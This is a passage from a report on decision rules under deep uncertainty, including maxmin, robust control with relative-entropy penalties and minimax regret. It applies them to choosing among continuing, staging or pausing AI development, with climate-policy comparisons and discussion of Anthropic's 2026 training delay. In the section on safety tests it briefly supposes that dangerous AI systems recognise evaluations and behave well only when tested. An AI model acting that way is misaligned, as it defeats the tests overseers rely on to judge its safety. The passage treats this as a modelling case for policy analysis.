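Planners who take ambiguity into account can still disagree about what to do. Chambers and Melkonyan compare maxmin with a *unanimity rule*, under which a planner leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability in the set. Unlike the other rules, it doesn't rank two options when each is better under some of the probabilities, and in that case the planner keeps the status quo.

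They apply both rules to a simple choice about the climate. The chance of warming above 5°C is between 4% and 12%. Compared with business as usual, a climate policy raises consumption by 20% if warming exceeds 5°C and lowers it by 2% if it doesn't. The maxmin planner judges both options at 12% and adopts the policy at every level of risk aversion they tried. The planner who requires unanimity never adopts it, because at 4% the policy looks worse than business as usual. An expected-utility planner who puts the chance at 7.5% adopts it if η, the measure of risk aversion used earlier, is 2 or more, but not if η is 1.75 or less.

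More scientific disagreement makes the maxmin planner more willing to act and the other planner less willing. In one calculation, the unanimity rule would favor any move toward the climate policy only if warming above 5°C destroyed at least 58% of consumption, instead of the assumed 22%.

Under the unanimity rule, the choice among the three AI policies depends on the status quo. If the status quo is Continue, the government keeps it, because Continue is best at 0.1%. If the status quo is Pause, the government can move to Staged, which beats Pause everywhere in the range, but not to Continue, which is worse than Pause at 25%. Maxmin recommends Staged in both cases.

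This looks like the argument over the burden of proof, in which one side wants evidence that AI is dangerous before slowing down and the other wants evidence that it is safe before continuing. Chambers and Melkonyan conclude that the choice between such rules is ethical and that no recommendation based on one of them is purely scientific. That seems right, though a government could still say which rule it is using.

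### Sure losses, changed plans and unwanted information

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that someone who has to bet on the unknown urn can flip a fair coin to choose the color. This gives them a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so they have no reason to pay extra for the 50–50 urn. Heal and Millner accept this for urns but point out that it depends on the symmetry between red and black. Policies lack that symmetry. A coin flip between Continue and Pause is worth 98.75 at p = 25%, halfway between their separate values of 97.5 and 100, so it provides no hedge.

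Another objection is that anyone who violates Savage's conditions can be led into bets that together are certain to lose money. The usual proof assumes that a person has one price for each bet and will buy or sell at that price. A maxmin planner has different prices for buying and selling. For a ticket that pays $100 if AI is dangerous, this planner would pay at most 10 cents but sell for no less than $25. This gap protects the planner from a sure loss when all the bets are on offer at once.

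The planner can still miss a sure gain. Suppose a dealer offers the same ticket for $20 and later offers, for $78, a ticket that pays $100 if AI is safe. In the worst case the tickets are worth 10 cents and $75, so the planner turns down each one when it is offered. Together they cost $98 and are certain to pay $100. If the planner considers the two offers together, maxmin recommends buying both. In government, this would mean that agencies should not each apply the rule to their own part of the problem.

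Aversion to ambiguity is harder to defend when decisions are made over time. In the earlier example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A planner who holds a bet on "red or yellow" pays $1 to swap it for "black or yellow", which raises the worst-case chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Someone then draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win, so the $1 was wasted. If it is not, the chance of red is at least 1/3, but the chance of black could be zero, so the planner pays another $1 to swap back. Either way, the planner ends up worse off than if they had kept the original bet.

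This planner broke a plan only because time passed and some news arrived, which economists call *dynamic inconsistency*. The planner would also have paid to avoid hearing the announcement, since it led to a swap that had looked bad beforehand.

The same thing could happen with AI safety tests. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 20%, so Staged is best at 108. A free test is available, which an AI system has a 50% chance of passing. If the test works as intended, a pass lowers p to 5% and a failure raises it to 35%. But perhaps dangerous systems recognize the test and behave well, in which case a pass raises p to 35% and a failure lowers it to 5%. Nobody knows which is true. After either result, a maxmin planner faces a range of 5% to 35% and chooses Pause, which is worth 100 in the worst case, against 99 for Staged. The planner would therefore rather not see the result, since seeing it lowers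 the value of their choice from 108 to 100. An expected-utility planner would never give up value to avoid a free test, because they can always ignore the result.

One of the two main replies from defenders of the rule is that the planner should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. The plan to go in stages whatever the test shows is worth 108, so a planner who can commit to it loses nothing. Committing is easier for an individual than for a government, whose successors may feel free to reconsider.

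The other reply, from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, is to choose the set of probabilities so that judgments before and after the news agree. In the AI example, the planner would have to allow from the start that p might be 35% after either a pass or a failure. The initial range is then 5% to 35%, and the planner chooses Pause at once. This removes the inconsistency but gives up the only point everyone agreed on, that p is 20%. Heal and Millner acknowledge that no ambiguity-averse rule can be consistent in every possible sequence of decisions, though such a rule can be made consistent in any particular sequence.

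The smooth rule has a similar problem. Millner and colleagues describe one version that values the whole future using today's weights on the rival models. It is inconsistent, because the planner will have revised those weights by the time the future arrives. A second version revises the weights at each step and is consistent, but it is much harder to compute. They used a simplified form of the second version, in which the planner never learns. With standard climate damages, it gave almost the same results as the first version.

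Heal and Millner consider these drawbacks worth accepting to avoid acting as if one knew probabilities that nobody knows, but they acknowledge that reasonable people disagree. The drawbacks are small for a single decision and larger for a policy like Staged, which is a series of decisions that depend on test results. A government that wants to use maxmin for such a policy should decide before each test what it will do if the system passes or fails.

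## Guarding against a wrong model: robust control

A government that uses maxmin expected utility still has to trust its range of forecasts, which went up to 25% in the three-policy example. But the forecasters may all be wrong about how AI could become dangerous, and then the true figure could lie outside their range.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent call this problem *misspecification*. It differs from ambiguity because the planner suspects that every available model is flawed in ways nobody has spotted. Hansen and Sargent took their answer from robust control theory, which engineers use to design controllers that work even when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong.

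### Charging an opponent for distortion

The planner starts with a *reference model*, a single best guess at the probabilities. They then imagine an opponent who changes those probabilities to make the chosen policy do as badly as possible. With no limit, the opponent would simply make disaster certain, so the planner charges a price θ for each unit of *relative entropy*, a measure of how far the distorted model is from the reference. If the reference chance of danger is p and the opponent changes it to q, the relative entropy is

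R = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

R is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. It is also the average strength of evidence, on a log scale, that one observation would give for the distorted model if that model were true.

This example uses 12.55%, the average of the two groups' forecasts, as the reference p. At θ = 30, the opponent incurs a penalty of 1.7 units of welfare for raising p to 25%, 12.3 for raising it to 50% and 46.7 for raising it to 90%. A low θ makes these penalties small, so it suits a planner who has little trust in the reference model.

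For each policy, the opponent picks the probabilities q that minimize the policy's expected utility plus the cost of the distortion:

Σ q_i u_i + θ Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i)

Here u_i is the policy's payoff in state i. At the minimum, no small shift of probability from one state to another can lower the total, which requires u_i + θ ln(q_i/p_i) to be the same in every state. The worst-case probabilities are therefore proportional to p_i exp(−u_i/θ). Since the probabilities must add up to 1,

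q_i = p_i exp(−u_i/θ) / E[exp(−u/θ)]

where E is the average under the reference model. Putting this back into the total gives the policy's value:

V = −θ ln E[exp(−u/θ)]

Economists call this rule *multiplier preferences*. The planner picks the policy with the highest V.

### Why the worst case depends on the policy

The last two columns of this table give the chance of danger that the opponent would choose for each policy.

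| θ | Continue | Staged | Pause | Worst-case danger, Continue | Worst-case danger, Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 112.7 | 112.3 | 100 | 14% | 13% |
| 30 | 59.6 | 102.3 | 100 | 92% | 51% |
| 20 | 41.3 | 95.6 | 100 | 99% | 74% |

The planner switches from Continue to Staged when θ falls below about 640, and from Staged to Pause when it falls below about 26.

The worst-case probabilities differ because the opponent gains more from distorting the odds under some policies than under others. The opponent multiplies the reference odds of danger by exp(gap/θ), where the gap is how much worse the policy does if AI is dangerous. At θ = 30, the odds rise 76-fold under Continue, which has a gap of 130, and about sevenfold under Staged, which has a gap of 60. Pause does equally well whether or not AI is dangerous, so the opponent gains nothing from distorting the odds and the chance of danger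 stays at 12.55%.

The planner does not believe any of these figures. If they thought the chance of danger was 51%, Staged would be worth only 89.1 and they would choose Pause. The multiplier planner adds back the opponent's 13.2-unit penalty, because a distortion that large is implausible under the reference model, and this brings Staged to 102.3.

The smooth rule from the last section is closely related to robust control. Hansen and Sargent show that if the opponent can only change the weights on the rival forecasts, this penalty produces a smooth rule with α = 1/θ. In the example, that opponent can raise p to at most 25%, and the planner switches to Staged only when θ falls to about 84. An opponent who can change p itself is much more dangerous, so in that case the planner already switches at θ = 640. As θ approaches zero, this rule becomes maximin and the planner pauses.

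Ranking policies by V is also the same as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(−u/θ), which is ordinary expected utility for someone more averse to risk. So a planner who sticks to one reference model and one θ, unlike the maxmin planner, never pays to avoid a free safety test. But it also means that nobody could tell from the planner's choices in the example whether they distrusted the model or just disliked risk. The payoffs were already supposed to include risk aversion, so only doubt about the model can justify adding more.

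### A catastrophe that could come at any time

In the example, nature decides once whether AI is dangerous. Suppose instead that a catastrophe arrives at a rate of λ a year. Let V be the value of carrying on and V_d the value after the catastrophe. If the opponent multiplies the rate by g, the penalty is θλ(1 − g + g ln g) a year, and the cheapest way to hurt the planner is to set

g = exp((V − V_d)/θ)

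The worst-case rate is therefore λ exp((V − V_d)/θ). It grows exponentially with the loss from catastrophe, V − V_d, so assigning extinction a very large loss makes the rate extremely large.

The next table is an added illustration with λ at 0.1% a year and θ at 30. In the middle column, V stays at the value it would have with no danger. In the last column, V falls to reflect the worst-case rate, with welfare discounted at 1% a year.

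| Loss from catastrophe | Worst-case rate per year, V unchanged | Worst-case rate per year, V adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.076 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 300 billion | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | about 10¹⁴² | 3.3 |

The last column is the correct one for a planner who looks ahead. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon places less value on continuing, so the opponent gains less by hastening it. The catastrophe rate then grows roughly in proportion to the loss instead of exponentially, but it is still extreme. With a loss of 10,000, the planner prepares for a catastrophe about four months away, compared with one every thousand years under the reference model.

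A single draw has no such limit. If disaster causes a loss of 1,000 units and θ is 30, the opponent makes disaster practically certain even if its reference probability is one in a million. Combining a very large loss for extinction with a low θ is therefore nearly the same as using maximin, and the reference probability hardly affects the choice.

Two Federal Reserve researchers have applied this method directly to AI, though to financial stability and not to extinction. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model harm from AI agents, which take actions on their own, as a series of sudden events. Their opponent makes harmful events both more frequent and more severe. If the size of each event follows an exponential distribution with mean m, and events arrive at rate Λ, the robust value of the yearly loss is

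Λm / (1 − m/θ)

Suppose an event comes once every ten years and costs 10 units on average, so the ordinary expected loss is 1 unit a year. At θ = 30, the robust figure is 1.5. It is 6 at θ = 12, and it becomes infinite once θ falls to 10, the average size of an event. (These numbers are illustrative.)

With a fat tail, the loss is infinite at every θ. This happens with any Pareto distribution of losses, even one with a finite mean, whereas expected utility has this problem only with some fat tails. If the smallest loss is 1 unit and the tail index is 2, the chance of a loss above 1,000 units is one in a million. At θ = 30, the opponent multiplies that chance by at least 3 × 10¹⁴.

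Nagaraj and Lee restore a finite answer by cutting off the largest losses, which they interpret as preventing an AI agent from taking catastrophic actions. This is a good reason to restrict what agents can do, if the restriction works. But if an analyst merely assumes a cutoff, Weitzman's objection to arbitrary cutoffs applies with more force, because the robust value depends exponentially on the cutoff.

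### Choosing θ

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose setting θ by how well a statistician could tell from the available data whether the reference model or the worst-case model produced it. If the models are almost identical, the statistician will be wrong nearly half the time. If they are very different, mistakes will be rare, and the planner can stop worrying about the worst-case model because the data would have shown if it were true.

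Each θ implies a worst-case model, and therefore an error rate for a statistician trying to tell that model from the planner's own. The planner decides how high this rate must be for the worst-case model to count as a serious possibility, then chooses the θ that gives that rate.

For example, suppose the worst-case model lowers average economic growth by a fifth of the usual year-to-year variation. If growth follows a bell curve and each year is independent, the statistician would choose the wrong model 31% of the time with 25 years of data. The error rate falls to 16% with 100 years and 2% with 400. A planner with a century of data should probably still guard against the lower-growth model.

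The method fails for an event that has never happened. The statistician would need to watch about eight civilizations develop advanced AI independently to distinguish a 12.55% chance of danger from the 51% in the worst case for Staged with an error rate below 10%. Distinguishing 12.55% from 25% would take about 60 civilizations. With none to watch, the error rate is 50% for every worst-case model, so the data cannot rule out any value of θ, however low.

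Smaller incidents provide some data, but mostly about ordinary faults. Nagaraj and Lee face the same problem with failures that hit every AI agent at once. A regulator may have seen one such failure or none, so the most important number in Nagaraj and Lee's model is also the hardest to estimate. They recommend assuming different values for such numbers and checking how much the results change.

Another approach is to try several values of θ and look at the probabilities they imply. Barnett, Brock and colleagues do this in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* because they regard the penalty as part of society's preferences, which researchers should not set. In the AI example, a planner might cap the worst-case probability for Continue at 25%, the worried group's starting median. That requires a θ of about 154. Staged is then worth 111.1, compared with 106.3 for Continue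 and 100 for Pause.

Inspecting the worst-case probabilities works best when policies can vary by degree, as carbon emissions can. The robust policy is then also the best choice for an ordinary expected-utility planner who holds a single worst-case probability, and an analyst can ask whether that probability is believable. With only three policies, the robust policy may not be the best one at its worst-case probability. At θ = 30, for example, Staged won even though its worst-case probability favored Pause. If the government could adopt a policy 62% of the way from Pause to Staged, that blend would be worth 104.3 and its worst-case probability would be 33%, the probability at which Staged and Pause tie.

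Relative entropy also treats every kind of mistake alike, although a planner usually trusts some parts of a model more than others. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026), which deals with statistical estimates in economics, suggests ruling out some models entirely and penalizing the rest by their distance from the baseline model. If the planner rules out any p above 25%, Staged is worth 106.1 at θ = 20 and no value of θ leads to Pause. The cap limits how high p can go in the worst case, but the planner again has to argue about where to set that limit.

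### An application to climate policy and research

The climate model by Barnett and colleagues is the fullest application of these ideas to a danger on the scale of AI. Its planner chooses how much carbon to emit and how much to spend on ordinary capital and on research into clean technology. A breakthrough would end emissions, and it arrives at a rate proportional to the stock of knowledge built up by past research.

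The planner has doubts about the productivity of capital, the response of the climate to emissions, the damage from warming and the arrival of the breakthrough. The planner starts with equal weights on 144 climate models. There are also 20 possible damage curves, and the planner learns which is right at some point after warming passes 1.5°C. Barnett and colleagues write the penalty as ξ. Its values are not comparable with those of θ in the three-policy example, because the two analyses measure welfare in different units.

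| | No doubt | Some doubt (ξ = 0.1) | More doubt (ξ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, share of output | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |
| Emissions, billions of tons of carbon | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Social value of research (no doubt = 100) | 100 | 151 | 231 |
| Social cost of warming (no doubt = 100) | 100 | 173 | 342 |

Research spending rises more than fivefold from the first column to the last, while emissions fall by only 9%. Emissions probably respond so little because cutting them gets steeply more expensive in the model as the cuts deepen. The difference does not arise because the planner gives warming less weight than research, since the social cost of warming rises even more than the value of research.

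Most of the effect comes from doubt about the breakthrough. If the planner doubts only that, research spending still reaches 2.23% of output at ξ = 0.05. If the planner doubts only the climate models, research spending rises from 0.63% to 0.64%.

Doubt about the model, including doubt that research will work, has two opposing effects on research spending. The opponent makes research look worse by delaying the breakthrough. In a simpler version of the model with no uncertainty about damage, the median wait grows from about 33 years to 66. But a breakthrough would also free the planner from most of their other worries, and this benefit grows with doubt. At moderate levels of doubt, the benefit outweighs the delay, so the planner spends more on research.

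At extreme levels of doubt, the effect of the delay starts to dominate. In the simpler version, research spending rises from 0.75% of output with no doubt to 2.88% at ξ = 0.01, then falls to 1.55% as doubt grows further, at ξ = 0.007. So even within this one model, more doubt does not always justify more spending on a solution.

The small response of emissions also depends on the method. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) looks for policies that hold up across many climate-economy models and favors rapid cuts, to avoid the combination of high emissions and high damage.

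### Research that creates the danger

Climate research in this model only helps, because it can end the danger but never cause it. But AI research that makes systems more capable could cause the catastrophe, and only safety research plays a role like that of clean technology. The climate result is therefore not a reason to spend more on AI research in general, and for much of that research the same reasoning supports spending less.

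The earlier example, with a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, can show both effects. Welfare is worth 130 if the catastrophe never comes and 0 after it does. Suppose safety research creates a small yearly chance of a breakthrough that ends the danger, while capability research raises the yearly chance of catastrophe. The table, also an added illustration, gives the value of a small change in each chance.

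| θ | Gain per percentage point of yearly breakthrough chance | Loss per 0.1 point of yearly catastrophe chance |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 14.0 | 15.4 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| 30 | 8.9 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

Safety research, like clean technology, gains value under moderate doubt and loses it under extreme doubt. Moderate doubt also makes capability research look more harmful. But at θ = 10, the planner cares less about added danger than it would with no doubt, because it already expects to lose most of the future. A very low θ therefore makes this planner close to fatalistic rather than more cautious.

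Economic models of AI growth mostly leave out this kind of doubt. Users of *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, can make its planner unsure how quickly AI will take over tasks, and the planner may then invest less. But the planner still has definite beliefs about the possible paths and does not suspect that they are wrong.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to the distinction that the climate model lacks. An AI lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research, which creates danger, and safety research, which reduces it. Nobody knows how productive safety research is. A regulator wants to promise a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a 12-month limit on delay, and the promises must hold at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out. The model therefore uses the worst case over a set of productivity levels, with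 no penalty for distance from a reference model.

Gan bases the numbers on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. No policy can fulfill both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the group's judgments imply. Gan also describes a policy that can fulfill them with productivity no more than 21% above that minimum. The lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original pace while its growing supply of chips allows more safety work. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

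A regulator who cannot rule out a productivity below Gan's minimum therefore cannot guarantee both limits, even if such a low value is very unlikely. Under multiplier preferences, the opponent's penalty would rise with each further cut in productivity, so an unlikely value would not determine the decision by itself. The regulator would then need a reference estimate of how well safety research works and a value of θ that reflects how far to trust that estimate.

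## Minimizing the largest regret: whether to pause or continue

A regulator who cannot even roughly estimate how well safety research works has no reference model to start from, but can still use *minimax regret*, a rule Savage proposed in 1951. The regulator works out how far each policy could fall short of the best alternative, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The rule suits the debate over pausing AI because each side mostly warns about the mistake the other would make.

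Anthropic, a leading AI company, faced a decision of this kind in late 2026. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

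Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. In the three-policy example, Anthropic has taken a small step from Continue toward Staged. The two writers disagree about Pause, with Amodei more worried about the regret of halting and Lifland about the regret of not halting.

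### Comparing each policy with the best alternative

The regret of policy c in state s is

R(c, s) = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)

Here w is welfare and d runs through every available policy, so the best policy in a state has a regret of zero there. The planner finds each policy's largest regret over all the states and picks the policy for which it is smallest:

min over c of max over s of R(c, s)

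As Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Savage suggested the rule in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. Savage thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst cases.

Maximin can go wrong if, for example, the planner also allows for a natural pandemic that would leave welfare at −48 under Continue, −49 under Staged and −50 under Pause. The pandemic is then the worst outcome for every policy, so maximin recommends Continue. That saves at most two units, and the rule takes no account of the 100 units that Continue could lose if AI is dangerous. The regrets in the pandemic are only 0, 1 and 2, too small to change the choice of a planner who minimizes regret.

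Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared maximin and minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. Always picking the option with the lowest expected cost, which no rule can beat in this test, would give 0.325 (calculated for this report). Minimax regret therefore did nearly as well without using the probabilities. But costs drawn this way never include a catastrophe many times worse than everything else, so the test is weak evidence about AI.

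The economist Charles Manski has long argued for minimizing the largest regret. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers planners who have no credible basis for a probability distribution. Their largest regret measures how far short of the best choice their ignorance could leave them. Regret also depends on how serious a mistake is. Medical researchers, by contrast, conventionally accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is, however serious each mistake would be for patients. Manski presents a policy chosen by minimizing the largest regret as reasonable rather than optimal, and choices under maximin and expected utility can be reasonable too.

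### Which situations count as possible

Suppose first that the planner considers just two situations, one in which AI is safe and one in which it is dangerous.

| Policy | Regret if AI is safe | Regret if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Pause | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The planner chooses Pause because its largest possible regret, from a needless halt, is 30 units, and each of the other policies could lead to more. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, so the planner would pause even if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was one in a million.

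The planner can use the experts' range of 0.1% to 25% by treating each value of p as a possible situation and comparing expected payoffs.

| Policy | Regret if p is 0.1% | Regret if p is 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Staged | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Pause | 29.9 | 5 | 29.9 |

Now the planner chooses Continue, which at worst yields 7.5 units less than Staged, if the worried group is right. Pause was the best option before but is now the worst, because if the skeptics are right it gives up 29.9 units for almost no extra safety.

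The first calculation is the second one with p ranging from 0, where AI is certain to be safe, to 100%, where it is certain to be dangerous. A planner who rules out no value of p therefore gets the first table. If the bottom of the range stays at 0.1%, the planner chooses Continue when the top is below about 28%, Staged when it is between 28% and 83%, and Pause when it is higher.

Minimax regret depends on both ends of the range, whereas maxmin expected utility depended only on the top. If the skeptics raised their estimate from 0.1% to 4%, the planner would switch to Staged, because Staged would then cost less even if the skeptics were right. When the choice is between Continue and Staged, minimax regret gives the same answer as averaging the two ends of the range, which also favored Continue, so in this version it is no more cautious than expected utility.

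*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes another way to combine regret with a set of probabilities. For each policy, the planner averages the regrets in the first table under each probability in the set and keeps the highest average. For the expert range this gives 25 for Continue, 17.5 for Staged and 30 for Pause. The planner chooses Staged, which has the lowest figure, so the same payoffs have now led to all three policies.

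The last two methods use the same range but compare the policies with different ideals. The second table compares each policy with the choice of someone who knows which forecast is right. If that forecast is 25%, this person chooses Staged and expects 105. Halpern and Leung compare each policy with the choice of someone who knows whether AI is dangerous, and who therefore continues if it is safe and pauses if it is not. At p = 25%, those choices yield 122.5 on average. Their method therefore adds 17.5 units to every policy's regret at 25%, but only 0.1 at 0.1%, which counts most heavily against Continue. If the dispute is about p, the second table's method seems fairer, because no planner could find out in advance how AI will turn out.

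Whether to use the expert range at all is a harder question. Dominitz and Manski think much of the skill in decision-making is listing a realistic set of possible states. A planner can err by listing too few, which assumes knowledge nobody has, or too many, which ignores credible information. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the forecasts are too unreliable to use might consider every p from 0 to 100% possible. With these payoffs, that person would choose Pause, although Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development.

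Adding a good outcome to the list can also change the planner's choice. Suppose the planner who ignores probabilities adds one in which AI is spectacularly beneficial, with payoffs of 200 for Continue, 185 for Staged and 100 for Pause. The largest regret of Pause rises to 100, and the planner chooses Staged, however unlikely the new outcome is. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who adopt such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

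### An option that nobody chooses

Minimax regret also depends on which policies are available. We can add a fourth policy, *Race*, to the example with two outcomes. *Race* means developing AI even faster with fewer precautions, and it is worth 180 if AI is safe and −20 if AI is dangerous.

| Policy | Regret if AI is safe | Regret if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 120 | 120 |
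| Continue | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Pause | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Adding Race to the options makes the planner switch from Pause to Staged, even though the planner rejects Race itself. Race raises the best payoff in the safe case from 130 to 180, which adds 50 to the regret of every other policy in that case. This hurts Pause most because its regret there was already the largest. Yet Pause would still beat each of the other three policies in a two-way choice.

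An expected-utility planner can also choose differently when an option is added, as happened earlier when Staged joined Continue and Pause, but only by switching to the new option. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and critics have objected since Savage's original paper that minimax regret lacks it. Comparing options two at a time by minimax regret can even produce a cycle. If A yields 3, 2 and 1 in three scenarios, B yields 1, 3 and 2, and C yields 2, 1 and 3, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

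Anderson and Zachary point out that people can exploit this weakness, especially when a planner is choosing among projects that companies propose. If Race promised 230 in the safe case instead of 180, the planner would choose Continue. An AI company that wanted to avoid a pause could therefore publicize a reckless plan that it expected the government to refuse. (With the experts' range, the government would have no reason to refuse it, because Race has the highest expected utility whenever p is below 40%.)

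Such a proposal cannot always change the decision. Jörg Stoye showed that minimax regret is the only decision rule that satisfies a set of eight axioms. Two of them, which Anderson and Zachary describe, are weaker versions of independence. Under the first, adding an option that is not chosen cannot change the decision if each option's payoff is the same in every scenario. Under the second, it cannot change the decision if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. Race can affect the choice only because it is the best policy if AI is safe, so a company could not change the decision by proposing a plan that is not the best in any scenario.

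A defender of the rule can say that a longer menu shows more of what is achievable. If Race is a real option, a planner could get 180 units in a safe world, so pausing gives up more than it seemed to before Race was added. Manski values regret because it measures distance from the best choice, and any such measure has to change when the best choice does.

But Pause is still 20 units worse than Staged if AI is safe and 40 units better if it is dangerous, whether or not Race is an option. This seems reason enough to call the dependence a defect. A government can reduce the problem by fixing the list of policies before anyone calculates regrets, and by leaving out policies it would never adopt.

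Options can also disappear. Suppose the government chooses Staged and then bans Race. If it recalculates without Race, it will switch to Pause, although it has learned nothing about AI. Halpern and Leung prove that, if no new information arrives, a planner can prevent these reversals by continuing to count lost options when calculating regret. If new information does arrive, counting lost options is still necessary but may not be enough.

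### Splitting a population between policies

So far the planner has had to choose one policy for everyone. Manski also considers planners who can divide a population, for example by giving some patients one treatment and the rest another. Suppose a planner could put a share z of the world under Continue and the rest under Pause. Regret would be 30(1 − z) if AI is safe and 100z if it is dangerous. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

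z = 30/(30 + 100) ≈ 23%

The largest regret is then 23.1 units, compared with 30 if everyone pauses. The share equals the value of p at which Continue and Pause tied under expected utility, since both calculations balance a possible loss of 30 against one of 100. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that minimax regret always recommends a mixture of two options when either might be better and the planner can mix them. If Staged is also available, an even split between Staged and Pause lowers the largest regret to 20, by this report's own calculation.

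Mixing Continue and Pause did not help the maxmin planner, but it helps here because the two policies fail in opposite cases. Manski compares mixing to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. The argument is strong for patients, because if a treatment turns out to be harmful, only those who received it suffer.

Manski's calculation assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else, which is not true of the risk of extinction from AI. Suppose countries with 23% of the world's people continue and the others pause. If the AI they build kills everyone, the pausing countries lose everything too, and the regret is 100, the same as if the whole world had continued. If AI is safe, the pausing countries still miss out on some of its benefits. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment often prevent planners from splitting a population even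 for ordinary treatments, but changing the law would not help when the risk of extinction is shared.

The planner could instead hold a lottery with a 23% chance of Continue for everyone. The expected regret is again 23.1, but if AI is dangerous, humanity either escapes entirely or loses everything, whereas dividing patients between treatments limits the harm to those who received the wrong one. If the lottery picked Continue, the planner would also have a reason to ignore the result, because Pause's largest regret would still be smaller.

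Diversification is still useful for decisions that do not expose everyone to the same failure. For example, a government could divide its safety budget among several lines of research, since one can succeed even if another fails.

### A climate study that used regret

Climate economists have applied the rule in more detail than anyone has for AI. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* builds 100 models of the world by combining five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of climate damage. It finds the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tests each path in all 100 models to calculate its regrets. Within each model it averages over uncertain parameters, so the method resembles the second calculation above, with models in place of forecasts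 of p.

The path that minimizes the largest regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths do so later, and 30% only after 2100. Under the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the candidate paths, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst combination of path and model.

Emitting about 500 billion tons too much carbon causes on average about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The highest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Without those models, the case for rapid cuts would probably be weaker.

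The researchers also found the path that maximizes expected welfare when all 100 models have equal weight. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to aversion to regret. However, the path they found with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, which casts doubt on this explanation. With equal weights, ranking paths by average regret is the same as ranking them by expected welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each model is a fixed number.

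These two paths should therefore differ only because the researchers chose one from the 100 candidates and could design the other from scratch. If so, much of the nearly thirty-year gap may come from the limited set of candidates. The date could also exaggerate the difference, since a path that has cut nearly all emissions by 2050 might still take decades to eliminate the rest.

The study has other limits. Its policies are fixed in advance, so they do not respond to new information. The researchers tried a second discount rate but left a fuller analysis for later. They also had few usable models of the cost of cutting emissions, so they explored the risks of fast action less thoroughly than those of slow action.

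That last limit matters for any comparison with AI. The three-policy example is biased in the same way, but more strongly, because Pause is worth 100 in both outcomes. If pausing could itself lead to disaster, its largest regret could be far more than 30.

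## Deciding when a worst-case rule is justified: the precautionary principle

*Maximin* needs less information than any of the rules discussed so far. The planner finds the worst outcome that each policy could have, then picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad:

max over a of min over s of u(a, s)

Here u(a, s) is the payoff of policy a in state s. In the three-policy example, the worst payoffs are 0 for Continue, 60 for Staged and 100 for Pause, so the planner chooses Pause. The rule does not use p, the probability of danger. Even if everyone agreed that p was one in a million, so that Continue was worth 129.9999 on average, the planner would still choose Pause because its worst payoff is 100. The planner would choose Continue only after excluding the dangerous state from the set of possible states.

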